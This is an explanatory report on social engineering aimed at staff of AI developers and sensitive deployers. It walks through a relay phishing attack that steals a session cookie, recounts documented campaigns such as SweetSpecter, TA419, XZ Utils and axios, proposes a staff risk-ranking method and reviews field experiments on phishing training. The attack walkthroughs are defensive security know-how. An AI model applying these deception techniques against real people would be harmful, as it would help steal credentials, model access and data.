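# Training and Testing Staff of AI Developers and Sensitive AI Deployers Against Social Engineering

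## Social engineering and what staff training is meant to do

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access, information or money. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* traces it through centuries of fraud and espionage. It became a concern of computer security in the 1990s and 2000s, as networks grew and security researchers saw that an attacker could enter a well-defended system by fooling someone with permission to use it. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, collects several official definitions. The narrowest covers only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, while the broadest adds gaining unauthorised access and committing fraud. The broad definition is more useful because it includes frauds in which no information is revealed, such as tricking a clerk into wiring money to a stranger.

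Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to steal a login or install malicious software. The story in the message is called the lure. The more recent definitions in NIST's entry *phishing* centre on a counterfeit website. The victim types their details into a fake login page, and the attacker uses them to pose as the victim on the real one. Phishing in bulk is cheap. In a study of how thieves might copy an AI model, RAND (2024) cited a ready-made phishing service that reportedly cost $400 a month, could get past common login codes and handled tens of thousands of emails monthly.

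Spear phishing is phishing written for one person or a small group, using facts about them. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described attackers who impersonated known figures to approach AI policy researchers, then tried to get into the researchers' cloud accounts. Attackers also phone their targets, which TechTarget's *What are social engineering attacks* lists as voice phishing, or "vishing". In video impersonation, the attacker joins a call with a colleague's face and voice, which AI software can now imitate.

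### From first message to stolen session

Frances Tull is a fictional employee who manages computing jobs at a company that trains AI models. What happens to her follows a real campaign, which Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes stage by stage. In less than two days in April 2026, the attackers targeted more than 35,000 people at over 13,000 organisations. Healthcare and life sciences accounted for 19% of the targets and financial services for 18%.

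An employee gets an email that seems to come from her employer's compliance office. She reads that someone has opened a conduct case about her and that the papers are attached. The attackers have put her employer's name in the text and added a line at the top saying that the message came through an authorised internal channel. Her company's mail filter let the email through. The attackers used an ordinary commercial email service and their own domains, so the email passed the standard sender check, which confirms that a message comes from the domain it names but not who owns that domain.

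Frances opens the PDF and follows a link to a series of checks that the attackers set up. On the first page, she has to solve a puzzle to prove that she is human. This feels like security to her, but Microsoft's analysts think the attackers put the puzzle there to keep automated scanners out. On the next page, she reads that the documents are encrypted. She types her email address, solves a second puzzle and sees a message saying that verification has succeeded.

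Finally, the attacker invites Frances to book a meeting about the case, for which she has to sign in to her Microsoft account. This begins a relay attack (also called "adversary-in-the-middle"), which uses a fake login page to pass the victim's login to the real site and keep the resulting session. The attacker's server shows Frances a working copy of Microsoft's login page, but the address in the browser bar is wrong. She types her password, and the server passes it to Microsoft. Microsoft's site requires a second proof of identity, and the server passes that request back to her. She taps "approve" on her phone, as she does most mornings. The real site then issues a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the user signed in on later visits. The attacker keeps the cookie and can now read Frances's mail and open her files without a password or a code.

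Microsoft's *From cookie theft to BEC* (2022), an earlier account of the method, stresses that it exploits no flaw in multifactor login (login that asks for something beyond a password). The thief takes the session that a successful login creates. Microsoft also said in 2022 that this works however the victim signs in, but that claim is too broad, because a phishing-resistant login, by security key or passkey, works only on the genuine site. If Frances had used one, the attacker's page could not have completed the login and there would have been no session to steal. By 2026 Microsoft had narrowed the claim to logins that are not phishing-resistant, in line with what RAND had written about security keys.

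A more patient attacker might have written to Frances alone, about a paper she had just posted. Another might have phoned her, pretending to be the help desk, and asked her to read out a code. In all these versions, she could have stopped the attack with a second-channel check, which means confirming a request through a different, already known route, such as calling the real compliance office at a number on file.

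### What attackers want

In this report, an AI developer is an organisation that trains advanced AI models and holds their weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million in training costs for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids those costs, but still has to learn the model's design and pay to run it, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

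The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though RAND counts at least one leading model, arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. Concern about theft therefore rests on the value of the weights and on lesser breaches, not on a known theft. Developers still take the risk seriously. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed protecting weights from theft as an aim of the security standard it described in May 2025.

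A session like Frances's would not normally give an intruder access to the model weights. RAND describes stolen logins as sometimes the whole attack, but an intruder may also use them to look for a colleague with more access or a tool that can grant it.

Unreleased research is easier to steal than model weights. Weights fill terabytes, but RAND points out that a model's design is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more employees need to know it. An attacker can get this knowledge through conversation, without stealing a login or sending an email that a filter might catch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes models that a developer runs only internally as high-value targets, and warns that they increase the damage a malicious insider can do. An insider threat is harm done by someone with legitimate access, whether willingly, under pressure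 or because they were deceived. Some people try to become insiders by deceiving recruiters. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic wrote in its share filing that it had been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them.

Some stolen credentials make further attacks possible. A code-signing certificate lets a company mark its software as genuine, so a thief could use one to pass off a malicious program as the company's own. In May 2026 attackers got into two OpenAI employees' devices through a poisoned open-source library. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that they took a limited set of credentials from code repositories that also held signing certificates. OpenAI found no misuse, but it replaced the certificates and made every Mac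 user update. Six weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's *Axios developer tool compromise*, another poisoned library had run inside the process that signs its Mac apps. Neither account describes a phished employee, but the incidents matter here because anyone with access to such repositories is worth phishing, whatever their rank.

Ordinary criminals target customer data and cloud access. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported two break-ins within a month at Fireworks, which supplies AI computing to more than 10,000 customers. The thieves took billing records, datasets and the credentials that let one program log in to another.

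A sensitive deployer (not a legal term) is an organisation whose AI systems could cause serious harm if someone hijacked them or stole their data. Hospitals, banks, power companies and government agencies can all qualify, and most of them have never trained a model. Attackers want their records. RAND notes that social engineering is the suspected cause of the largest breach of US federal data in history, at the government's personnel office. Attackers may also want control of the system. In 2015, attackers used spear phishing to collect logins at a Ukrainian power distributor and took over part of the grid. Neither case involved AI, but attackers can use the same deception to reach an AI system protected by the same kind of login.

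Access to restricted models is the newest target for attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. The contractors did not take model weights or customer data. A hospital or agency with approved access to such a model holds a similar key, and a caller can trick its staff into giving it away.

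The most capable states are harder to defend against than any of these criminals. RAND grades the protection of model weights from security level 1 (SL1), which is enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a developer could reach SL3 in about a year with its own money, but would need at least five years and a government's help to reach SL5. Staff training cannot close the gap between SL3 and SL5.

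### How employers train and what they count

Most programmes combine three measures. The first is an awareness course, which teaches security to all staff on a schedule, usually once a year. The second is simulated phishing, in which an employer tests its staff by sending them harmless phishing messages. The third is embedded training, which is shown only to those who fail a simulated message, at the moment they fail. For example, an employee who clicks the link sees a short lesson on what they missed instead of a fake login page. Some employers use non-embedded training instead, and send feedback on the simulated message to everyone later, whether or not they failed.

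The company studied in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) tested its staff on a fairly typical schedule. Staff received the first simulated message in January 2024, before any mandatory training, to give a baseline. More followed through the year, always in working hours and never with the same template twice. The researchers split staff into 30 random groups so that colleagues would be less able to warn one another. This makes the measurement cleaner, but it also suppresses the warnings an employer would badly want during a real attack.

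These tests measure the click rate, which is the share of recipients who follow the link, and the reporting rate, which is the share who report the message to the security team. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs from 17 simulated campaigns at a large American university between 2016 and 2020, covering 192,840 messages to 19,341 employees. The click rate was 12.47% and the reporting rate was 5.62%. When a test also asked for a password, 2.99% gave one.

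### Four aims that come apart

Training might have any of four aims, and the people who run it seldom say which. The aim might be for Frances to recognise the email as a deception, to refuse the request whether or not she recognises the deception, to report it, or to follow a checking procedure and call the compliance office, as staff do with any unexpected request to sign in.

Staff can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. An employee who spots the fraud and deletes it without reporting it protects their own account but leaves colleagues exposed. A help-desk worker may suspect a caller and still reset the password because the caller is angry and claims to be a vice-president. Someone who follows the checking procedure doesn't need to recognise the fraud, which makes procedures especially useful when the forgery is good. A person can also fall for an attack and then report it,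 which is why Hydari and colleagues treat clicking and reporting as separate outcomes. If Frances clicks, signs in, feels uneasy and calls security within five minutes, she counts as a failure in the click rate, but her call gives the company its best chance to cancel the stolen session before anyone uses it.

Click rates and report rates capture these aims badly. In the university logs, at least 82 of every 100 messages drew neither a click nor a report. Some of those recipients saw through the lure, but many probably never read it, since only about 35% of messages registered as opened in the campaigns that tracked opening. A low click rate can therefore reflect people who were busy or away as well as people who were vigilant. Click rates also don't measure whether anyone would make the phone call. One measure can even worsen while the other improves. Hydari and colleagues estimate that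 clicking and then receiving the lesson made people more likely to click next time and also, very slightly, more likely to report.

Lowering the click rate may do little to prevent losses, such as an attacker using an employee's session, a payment being sent or a file being copied. Suppose an attacker sends one message to 100 employees, each of whom has a 2.99% chance of giving up a password, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0299)^100, or about 95%. Halving the individual rate would be a very good result for a training programme, but the chance would still be 78%, which is only a small setback for an attacker who needs one password. A stolen password is less likely to lead to a loss if the other 99 employees report the message quickly, or if a password alone does not give access.

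The other question is what regulators, customers and boards should require. They could ask for a set number of hours of teaching, a maximum click rate, a time limit for reporting, or a login that stays secure even when an employee is fooled. These requirements have different costs, and an employer could provide all the required teaching and Frances could still lose her session to an attacker.

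## Working out which staff will be targeted, from attacks on record

An employer with limited time for training needs to know which of its employees attackers will approach. Only a handful of attacks on people who work on AI are public, but several accounts are detailed enough to show whom the attackers picked and how the attacks began. Some attackers wrote directly to an AI developer's staff. Others impersonated an employee to deceive an outsider, or deceived the volunteers who maintain software that AI developers use.

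### The emails to OpenAI's staff

In May 2024, fewer than ten people received an email from someone who claimed to have had problems with an AI tool and to have described them in an attached file. Proofpoint, which sells email security, reports in its *Security Brief* that all the recipients appeared to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. The sender used a free email account and showed an interest in reaching "technical personnel". Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a document full of error messages while a hidden program gave the attacker control of the computer, including the ability to log keystrokes and copy files.

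That October, OpenAI disclosed that a group called SweetSpecter had sent malicious emails to some of its employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a sender who posed as a ChatGPT user asking for support. The attachment had the same name as the one Proofpoint had analysed, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email. The two companies almost certainly described the same campaign, so a count of attacks on AI developers should include it only once.

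OpenAI adds that the attackers wrote to personal addresses as well as work ones. Its filters kept the emails out of work inboxes, but an employer's filter does not cover private accounts. OpenAI calls the attempt a failure without explaining what happened to the emails sent to personal addresses. If any arrived, the recipient's own caution was probably the main defence left.

The evidence that the attackers spoke Chinese is moderately firm, but the evidence about who sent them is weak. Proofpoint found signs of Chinese-speaking operators in the group's earlier campaigns and thought they were probably after non-public information about generative AI, but it did not link the activity to a state's objectives with high confidence. OpenAI calls the group "suspected China-based", relying partly on a source it does not name. China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations of this kind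 (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*).

Neither company gives the recipients' job titles. Proofpoint reports that almost all the addresses the group used across its campaigns appeared to be publicly available, so people were probably targeted partly because they were easy to find. The request for technical personnel also suggests that the attackers would have settled for someone who could introduce them to an engineer, such as a user-support worker with no access to model weights.

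### The invitations to policy experts

The group that approached AI policy researchers in 2026, which Proofpoint tracks as TA419, spent longer on its deception. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the group has targeted think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. In July 2026 it wrote to American AI policy specialists posing as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist.

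The opening emails contained nothing harmful. They invited recipients to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls. Only people who replied received a link, which led to a relay attack on their Microsoft account. Markovic (2026) reports in *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* that the attackers drew a fake Chrome window inside the web page and put the login form there. Such a window can display any address the attacker chooses, so an employee who has learned to check the address bar may end up checking a fake one.

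In February the same group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and written to an analyst at an American think tank. Markovic gives the subject line as "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". People were publicly debating the US military's use of Anthropic's models at the time, so an analyst in the field could easily have believed the company wanted an outside opinion.

The sender of that email impersonated an Anthropic employee to target the analyst. A developer therefore needs to know which of its staff an attacker would find useful to impersonate, as well as whose accounts would be useful. Even a policy lead with no access to anything valuable may need a published way for outsiders to check that a message is genuine. Proofpoint advised people in the field TA419 targets to treat unexpected professional approaches as the possible start of an attack and to verify them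 by an independent route.

Mascellino does not name anyone who lost an account, so it is hard to tell how well the method worked. The link to China is based on Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), the first public report on the group. Proofpoint thinks the campaigns probably give Chinese intelligence information on how American AI policy is developing. That fits the choice of targets, but it is one company's judgement.

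### The volunteers who maintain shared software

Most software contains libraries, ready-made code that other people maintain, often unpaid. An attacker who controls a popular library can reach thousands of companies without writing to any of their staff.

The best-known attempt began in 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan started sending useful improvements to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, maintained it alone. During 2022 several other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Collin eventually gave Jia Tan the right to publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the attackers into affected machines through the remote-login service.

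Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to XZ Utils and raised the alarm in March 2024. Most widely used Linux systems had not yet adopted the bad version. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many researchers suspect a state because whoever ran the operation was so patient. That is a reasonable guess, but patience is weaker evidence than a technical trace.

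The attack on axios, a library that helps programs exchange data over the web, took about two weeks. Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, described the deception in a post-mortem, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. Apparent colleagues shared LinkedIn posts in its channels, and the workspace included what Saayman presumed were fake profiles of the company's team and of other software maintainers. Saayman then joined a video meeting with what seemed to be several people. A message said that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he took for a Microsoft Teams component, which gave the attackers control of his computer and of the account that publishes axios.

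On 31 March 2026 the attackers published two poisoned versions of the library. Users noticed within about forty minutes and posted warnings, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Another member of the project then spotted the deletions, told the community and contacted npm, the service that distributes the library. Npm removed both versions less than three hours after the first appeared. The recovery depended on a second person who had some authority over the project and could raise the alarm through a channel the attackers did not control through the stolen account.

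Saayman was one of many targets. The Hacker News (2026) lists maintainers of several other widely used libraries whom the same attackers approached without success. Pelle Wessman was invited to record a podcast, but the recording site showed an error and offered an app to fix it. Wessman refused to run the app, then refused to type a command the attackers suggested instead, and they deleted the conversation and broke off contact. Jean Burellier, whom a supposed company representative had contacted on LinkedIn, declined a similar update and suggested another time for the call. The attackers then removed Burellier from their Slack workspaces and deleted the messages there. Both maintainers only had to refuse to install something during a call, without proving that the other party was an impostor.

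This case has the firmest attribution of the set. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues at Google's threat intelligence group blame UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. Paganini (2026) explains in *Google links Axios npm supply chain attack to North Korea-linked APT UNC1069* that the attribution is based on the malicious program, an updated version of one already associated with the group. Microsoft reached the same conclusion, according to CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*.

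OpenAI, whose app-signing process ran the poisoned library, was probably not the intended target. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not get the signing certificate. It traces the exposure to a process that did not pin its software to exact versions and had no minimum waiting period for new releases. Waiting even one day would have kept this version out. OpenAI then began introducing waiting periods, but two employee devices had not yet received the new settings when attackers reached them through another library in May. Training OpenAI's staff would not have helped Saayman, so a developer has to defend against this route mainly with technical rules.

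Attackers can also gain access through contractors. If an outsider had tricked one of the data-labelling contractors who misused Anthropic's models, they could have used the same access key.

### What the attackers had in common

The attackers wrote to very few people. The 2024 campaign had fewer than ten recipients, and the February email impersonating an Anthropic employee went to a single analyst. In 2024, Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* called such a narrow campaign rare, but the 2026 cases make it look less unusual. When an attacker writes to only one person, the target has no colleague who received the same message and could warn them. A mail filter that looks for the same text arriving in many inboxes won't detect the message either.

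In three of the four campaigns, the first contact was harmless. TA419 sent an invitation, Jia Tan sent working code and the axios attackers started a conversation. SweetSpecter put the malicious file in its opening email, and OpenAI's filters caught it. Four cases are too few to show that starting with a harmless message works better. They do show that "don't click links from strangers" is incomplete advice, because a sender can stop being a stranger before the link or download arrives. The danger comes when a new contact asks for something that changes access, such as a login, an installation or the right to publish.

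Many of the approaches were flattering. An invitation to advise a committee, appear on a podcast or meet a founder suggests that the recipient's work matters, and these recipients' work did matter. But SweetSpecter asked for help and Jia Tan offered it, so a rule to distrust compliments would have missed both. All the pretexts fit the target's normal work. Support staff, for example, hear about faults every day, and maintainers are usually glad of a competent volunteer.

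The attackers also used channels the employer could not see, namely personal email, LinkedIn and their own Slack workspaces. A security team that watches only company mail would have seen little of the axios deception. The security researcher Taylor Monahan told The Hacker News that these North Korean attackers have a history of taking over one victim's accounts and using them to approach the next, so even a familiar account may not be safe.

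These cases are good evidence of what attackers try, but not of how often they try it or succeed. Companies that sell email protection found many of these cases, so email is well covered and phone calls hardly appear. Failed attacks are also easier to publish than successful ones, which a victim may conceal or never discover. Developers seem to expect more than the public record shows. Constantin reports that AI companies are hiring from US intelligence to counter state espionage.

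### Drawing up the list

The security lead should use the systems' permission records to identify everyone who can copy the model weights, release code under the company's name, reset someone's login, or approve a payment. A list based on job titles will miss people, because staff keep access after they stop needing it.

For each person on the list, the security lead then checks who else could gain or grant the same access. Someone who can reset an engineer's login, or add people to the group allowed to read the weights, can reach the weights in two steps. The security lead adds that person to the list and repeats the check until no new names appear.

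The next group is people who handle contact between strangers and the staff already listed. An executive assistant may read a director's mail. Recruiters open files from strangers and can also let an impostor into the company, which Anthropic has told investors it expects people to attempt. User-support staff receive the kind of message that SweetSpecter forged. Policy and communications staff are useful to impersonate. Contractors belong on the same list as employees, since who pays them makes no difference to an attacker.

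The last step is to rank all staff by access and public visibility. To judge visibility, someone outside the security team should spend an afternoon searching for staff as an attacker would, in author lists, conference programmes, public code and professional networking sites. That person should also record whether personal addresses turn up.

### A 60-person developer

Suppose that Frances Tull's employer has 60 staff, of whom 12, including Frances, can reach the weights. Six people can release code, three can reset logins and four can approve payments. That makes 25 entries but only 19 people, because six of the entries are second powers held by people who can reach the weights. The technical chief, for example, can also approve payments.

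The follow-up check finds two contractors who run the help desk at night and can reset logins. The security lead then adds an assistant, two recruiters, four user-support staff, three policy staff and three contractors who label data. The list now has 29 employees and five contractors, for a total of 34 people.

Each person gets a score from 1 to 3 for access and another for visibility. An access score of 3 means the person can, without help, copy the weights, release code, or reset the login of someone who can do either. A 2 means they can approve payments or read the mail of someone who scores 3, and everyone else gets a 1. A visibility score of 3 means the person's job involves answering strangers, or callers they cannot see. A 2 means their name and role are public, and a 1 means they are hard to find. Multiplying the two scores gives a rough ranking of staff.

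| People | Number | Access | Visibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk (two employees, two contractors) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Technical chief, and two researchers who answer questions about the company's public code | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Other staff with weight access and a public profile, including Frances | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Engineers who release code but cannot reach the weights | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
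| Chief executive | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Assistant to the chief executive and technical chief | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Finance staff | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Staff with weight access and no public profile | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Recruiters, user-support and policy staff | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Data-labelling contractors | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are judgements, and a 6 does not mean twice the danger of a 3, so it is worth checking whether the ranking changes when the two scores are added instead of multiplied. Here, the same 16 people are at the top either way.

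The formula ranks the four low-profile people who can reach the weights too low. It puts them level with the recruiters, although a mistake by any one of the four could let an attacker steal the model. A single conference talk could also end their low profile. The security lead should move them up, which brings the priority group to 20. Eight of the 20 cannot reach the weights themselves and two are not employees, so a company that prepared only "the twelve" would leave out the entire help desk.

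The help desk scores high because of what its staff can do and because they take requests from people they cannot see, although none of the attacks described above began with a call to a help desk. A company whose help desk can no longer reset sensitive logins on its own could reasonably score it lower.

Before anyone relies on the bottom row, someone should sign in with a contractor's account and check what it can access. The labelling contractors in the Anthropic case were also supposed to have narrow access.

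The nine staff in recruiting, support and policy will probably receive more approaches from strangers than anyone else on the list, and their main risk is passing an impostor on to a colleague. The 31 employees who are not on the list still need ordinary protection, because bulk emails like the one that fooled Frances reach people regardless of how important they are.

The company should keep a separate list of outside software that runs in its most sensitive processes, such as signing apps or training models, and record how many people maintain each piece. New releases of a library maintained by one tired volunteer deserve the most caution. Both lists would help an attacker, so few people should be able to read them. The security lead should revise them whenever someone changes jobs, a contractor starts or leaves, or a staff member becomes better known.

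## Judging whether phishing training works: the field experiments

Many companies sell the standard package of an annual awareness course plus simulated phishing with embedded training. To learn whether it works, an employer has to compare staff who got it with similar staff who did not, testing both groups with the same messages in the same months. Few employers do this, partly because leaving people untrained looks irresponsible and may break a compliance rule. In a handful of organisations, though, chance decided who received training, so the trained and untrained groups were alike at the start. The results of these experiments range from a small benefit to a small harm.

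### A benefit of 1.7 percentage points

The most informative experiment ran at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, over eight months of 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results for 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses, and finance, personnel and IT staff. The hospital sent each employee one simulated phishing message a month, using ten lures in all, and counted a click on the link as a failure.

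The hospital randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950. In the untrained group, anyone who clicked a phishing link saw only a "page not found" error. In the other four, anyone who clicked immediately saw a lesson. Two groups got a page to read and two got a question-and-answer exercise. In each pair, one group got a general lesson and the other got a lesson that pointed out the warning signs in the message the person had just fallen for.

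Averaged over the ten lures, about 14% of untrained staff clicked, compared with about 12% of staff in the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. In a small trial that could easily be luck, but with this many staff it almost certainly was not. Ho and colleagues also report the result as a 9.5% reduction relative to the untrained group, which a company selling training could honestly advertise. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* instead rounds the difference in points to 2%.

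The choice of lure mattered far more than training. 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about resetting an Outlook password, and 30.8% fell for one about a change to the vacation policy. Trained and untrained staff fell for the vacation message about equally often. Training made the largest relative difference with a warning about a login account, which 3.4% of untrained staff clicked, compared with about 1.1% of trained staff.

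Suppose an attacker sent a message of average persuasiveness to each of the 20 priority staff at Frances Tull's company, and each decided independently whether to click. At the hospital's rates, the chance of at least one click would be about 95% without training and 92% with it.

Embedded training also reaches few people at a time. In a typical month about 10% of the hospital's staff clicked, so the other 90% got no lesson. Many of them needed one too, since 56% of all staff clicked at least once over the eight months, and hundreds avoided seven messages before clicking on the eighth. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of the whole programme, including on people who never saw a lesson. That is the right measure for an employer deciding whether to buy the programme, but it doesn't show how much a lesson would help someone who read it.

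### Lessons that most people closed

Few of the hospital's staff read the training material. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Depending on the format, between 37% and 51% of sessions were recorded as lasting zero seconds, though browsers that block the timing script may account for some of those. Staff were no less likely to finish a repeat session than their first, so the low completion rate was not simply due to their growing tired of the lessons.

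An experiment at a medium-sized organisation in the Washington area had the same problem in 2011. Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, sent three messages, several months apart, to 1,359 of its 6,000 workers. Everyone who clicked learned that the message was a phish. Those in four of the five groups also got a lesson on how to spot one. The lesson's wording stressed either gains or losses, to the reader or to colleagues.

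Neither the lesson nor its wording made a detectable difference to click rates. Among people who had clicked on the first message, 34% of those shown a lesson clicked on the second, compared with 36% of those shown only the notice. In the third round, the typical visitor kept the lesson open for about half a minute, though reading all of it took more than a minute. Some staff reasonably closed the training page because they suspected it was part of the attack.

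This experiment is weaker evidence against training than it first seems. Only 173 people in the comparison group had clicked on the first message, so the data are consistent with anything from a 10-point improvement to a 5-point deterioration. The hospital's 1.7 points is well within that range. The comparison group also found out that they had been caught, which may be most of what an embedded lesson teaches, so Caputo and colleagues tested only the value of the explanation.

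If the trouble is that people don't read the lessons, those who do should benefit. At the hospital, staff who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on later phishing emails than staff who were given exercises but never completed one. This is the study's most encouraging result, but also one of its least secure, because staff chose whether to finish, and those who did may already have been more careful.

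Ho and colleagues reply that if careful people were the whole explanation, those who finished the plain reading page should also have clicked less, and they did not. This argument has some force, but people could finish the page by pressing a button at the bottom, while finishing the exercise meant answering every question. The exercise may therefore have been better at separating careful people from the rest. Completion rates give this idea mixed support. Of those assigned the general versions, 16% finished the exercise and 33% the page, but the versions tailored to the message had almost equal rates. An employer could settle the matter by randomly choosing half of the people who click and requiring them to finish the training.

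### A company where trained staff clicked more

One large experiment found that training did harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) reports on an experiment run with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing messages to each of 14,733 employees chosen at random. Half of these employees saw a training page with an explanation, tips, a video and optional quizzes if they fell for a message, and the other half did not.

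Staff in the trained half clicked 3,593 times and those in the untrained half 3,087 times. The gap was wider for what Lain and colleagues call dangerous actions, such as typing in a password or letting an attached document run a hidden program. Trained staff took 2,730 of these and untrained staff 2,155, a difference of 27% that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference was also larger among people who fell for more than one message. This is what we would expect if the training page caused it, because staff saw the page only after falling for a message.

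Lain and colleagues suggest that the lesson may make people careless by giving them a false sense of security. They sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants and got 151 complete responses. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Perhaps some thought the page had stopped a real attack and concluded that clicking at work was safe. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a small group of volunteers, and nothing links their answers to their later clicks.

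Two other studies found patterns that look as if training made people more likely to click. At the hospital, each additional plain page that someone completed was associated with about 18% higher odds of clicking. At the American university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 20% of people who had clicked on one message clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not. But people complete several lessons only if they fail repeatedly, so some of this reflects that repeat clickers were already more prone to clicking. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of the university's gap to lasting differences between people, and only 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points to having clicked and seen the lesson. Because everyone who clicked saw the lesson, they cannot separate its effect from the effect of having clicked and come to no harm.

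The randomised groups at the hospital are the better check on the harm Lain and colleagues found. The hospital's general reading page resembled the one at the logistics company, yet the group that got it clicked less than the untrained group on nine lures out of ten. Showing people a page of advice therefore doesn't always do harm, but it could, so employers should keep an untrained group for comparison.

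The same company also tested putting a banner above messages to warn readers that they looked suspicious. Staff who saw no banner clicked 3,964 times, and an equally large group who saw a short banner clicked 1,427 times. This reduction of nearly two thirds is far larger than any that training achieved in these experiments. It probably overstates what a banner would do in daily use, because the company put these banners only on its simulated messages, and staff may have learned that a banner meant a test. A real filter would also miss some attacks and leave them without a banner.

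### Courses that staff had to finish

The evidence above concerns voluntary lessons, but the hospital's annual awareness course was compulsory and dealt largely with social engineering. Staff took it on a rolling schedule, so in any month some had just finished it while others had done so almost a year before. If the course improved staff's judgement, those who had finished it recently should have clicked on phishing links less often than those who had taken it longer ago.

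Staff who had taken the course more recently were not significantly less likely to click. Each additional 30 days since the course was associated with 0.2% lower odds of clicking, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*, Ho said that insurers' and regulators' training requirements "are probably not providing good value in their current form".

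Everyone at the hospital had to take the course, so this comparison would not detect a benefit that lasted for years. But it is strong evidence against the usual reason for repeating a course every year, which is that people need a refresher.

*Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. One group of 6,023 watched fifteen short videos and took a quiz. Another 6,026 did the same and then practised on sample emails with instant feedback. The remaining 462 were a control group, trained only after the study. Each person received one simulated phishing message within three months of the course. Everyone counted in the trained groups had completed the course, so skipped lessons cannot explain the result.

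The click rate was 10.5% among trained staff and 9.8% among untrained staff. Trained staff reported 9.7% of the messages and untrained staff 8.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's title overstates what the experiment can show, because the firm's compliance rules limited the untrained group to 462 people. At that size, the margin of error on the click rates is almost three points either way. The experiment rules out a large benefit but could not have detected one as small as the hospital's.

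Rozema and Davis rated each lure's difficulty on a scale developed at NIST. Trained staff clicked on easy and medium lures about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than untrained staff, but on hard lures about 5 points less often. Rozema and Davis count this pattern as non-significant, although its probability of arising by chance (1.4%) is below the usual 5% threshold. If the pattern held up, it would matter a good deal to AI developers, whose attackers tend to send hard lures, so it deserves a second experiment. But at most about 170 untrained people can have received a hard lure, which is too few for the result to guide a training budget.

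The project's earlier results looked more hopeful. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a conference poster, stated "Training has an impact!" and recommended interactive exercises. It covered about 4,000 staff, among whom the interactive group reported phishing 37% more often than the untrained group and 25% more often than the group that only watched videos. In the full sample, those advantages shrank to about 11% and 4%.

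The most likely explanation is that the early sample was small. If the untrained group made up the same share of it as of the final sample, it had about 150 members, of whom about 13 would have reported the message. A difference of five reports could then create or erase a 37% gap. Giving the increase in relative terms also made it sound larger, since a 37% increase on a reporting rate near 9% is only about three more people in a hundred. Rozema and Davis called the effect modest in the abstract, but not in the poster's list of findings.

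### The four results side by side

The table gives the share of simulated messages that staff clicked on. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures, and a minus sign means trained staff clicked less.

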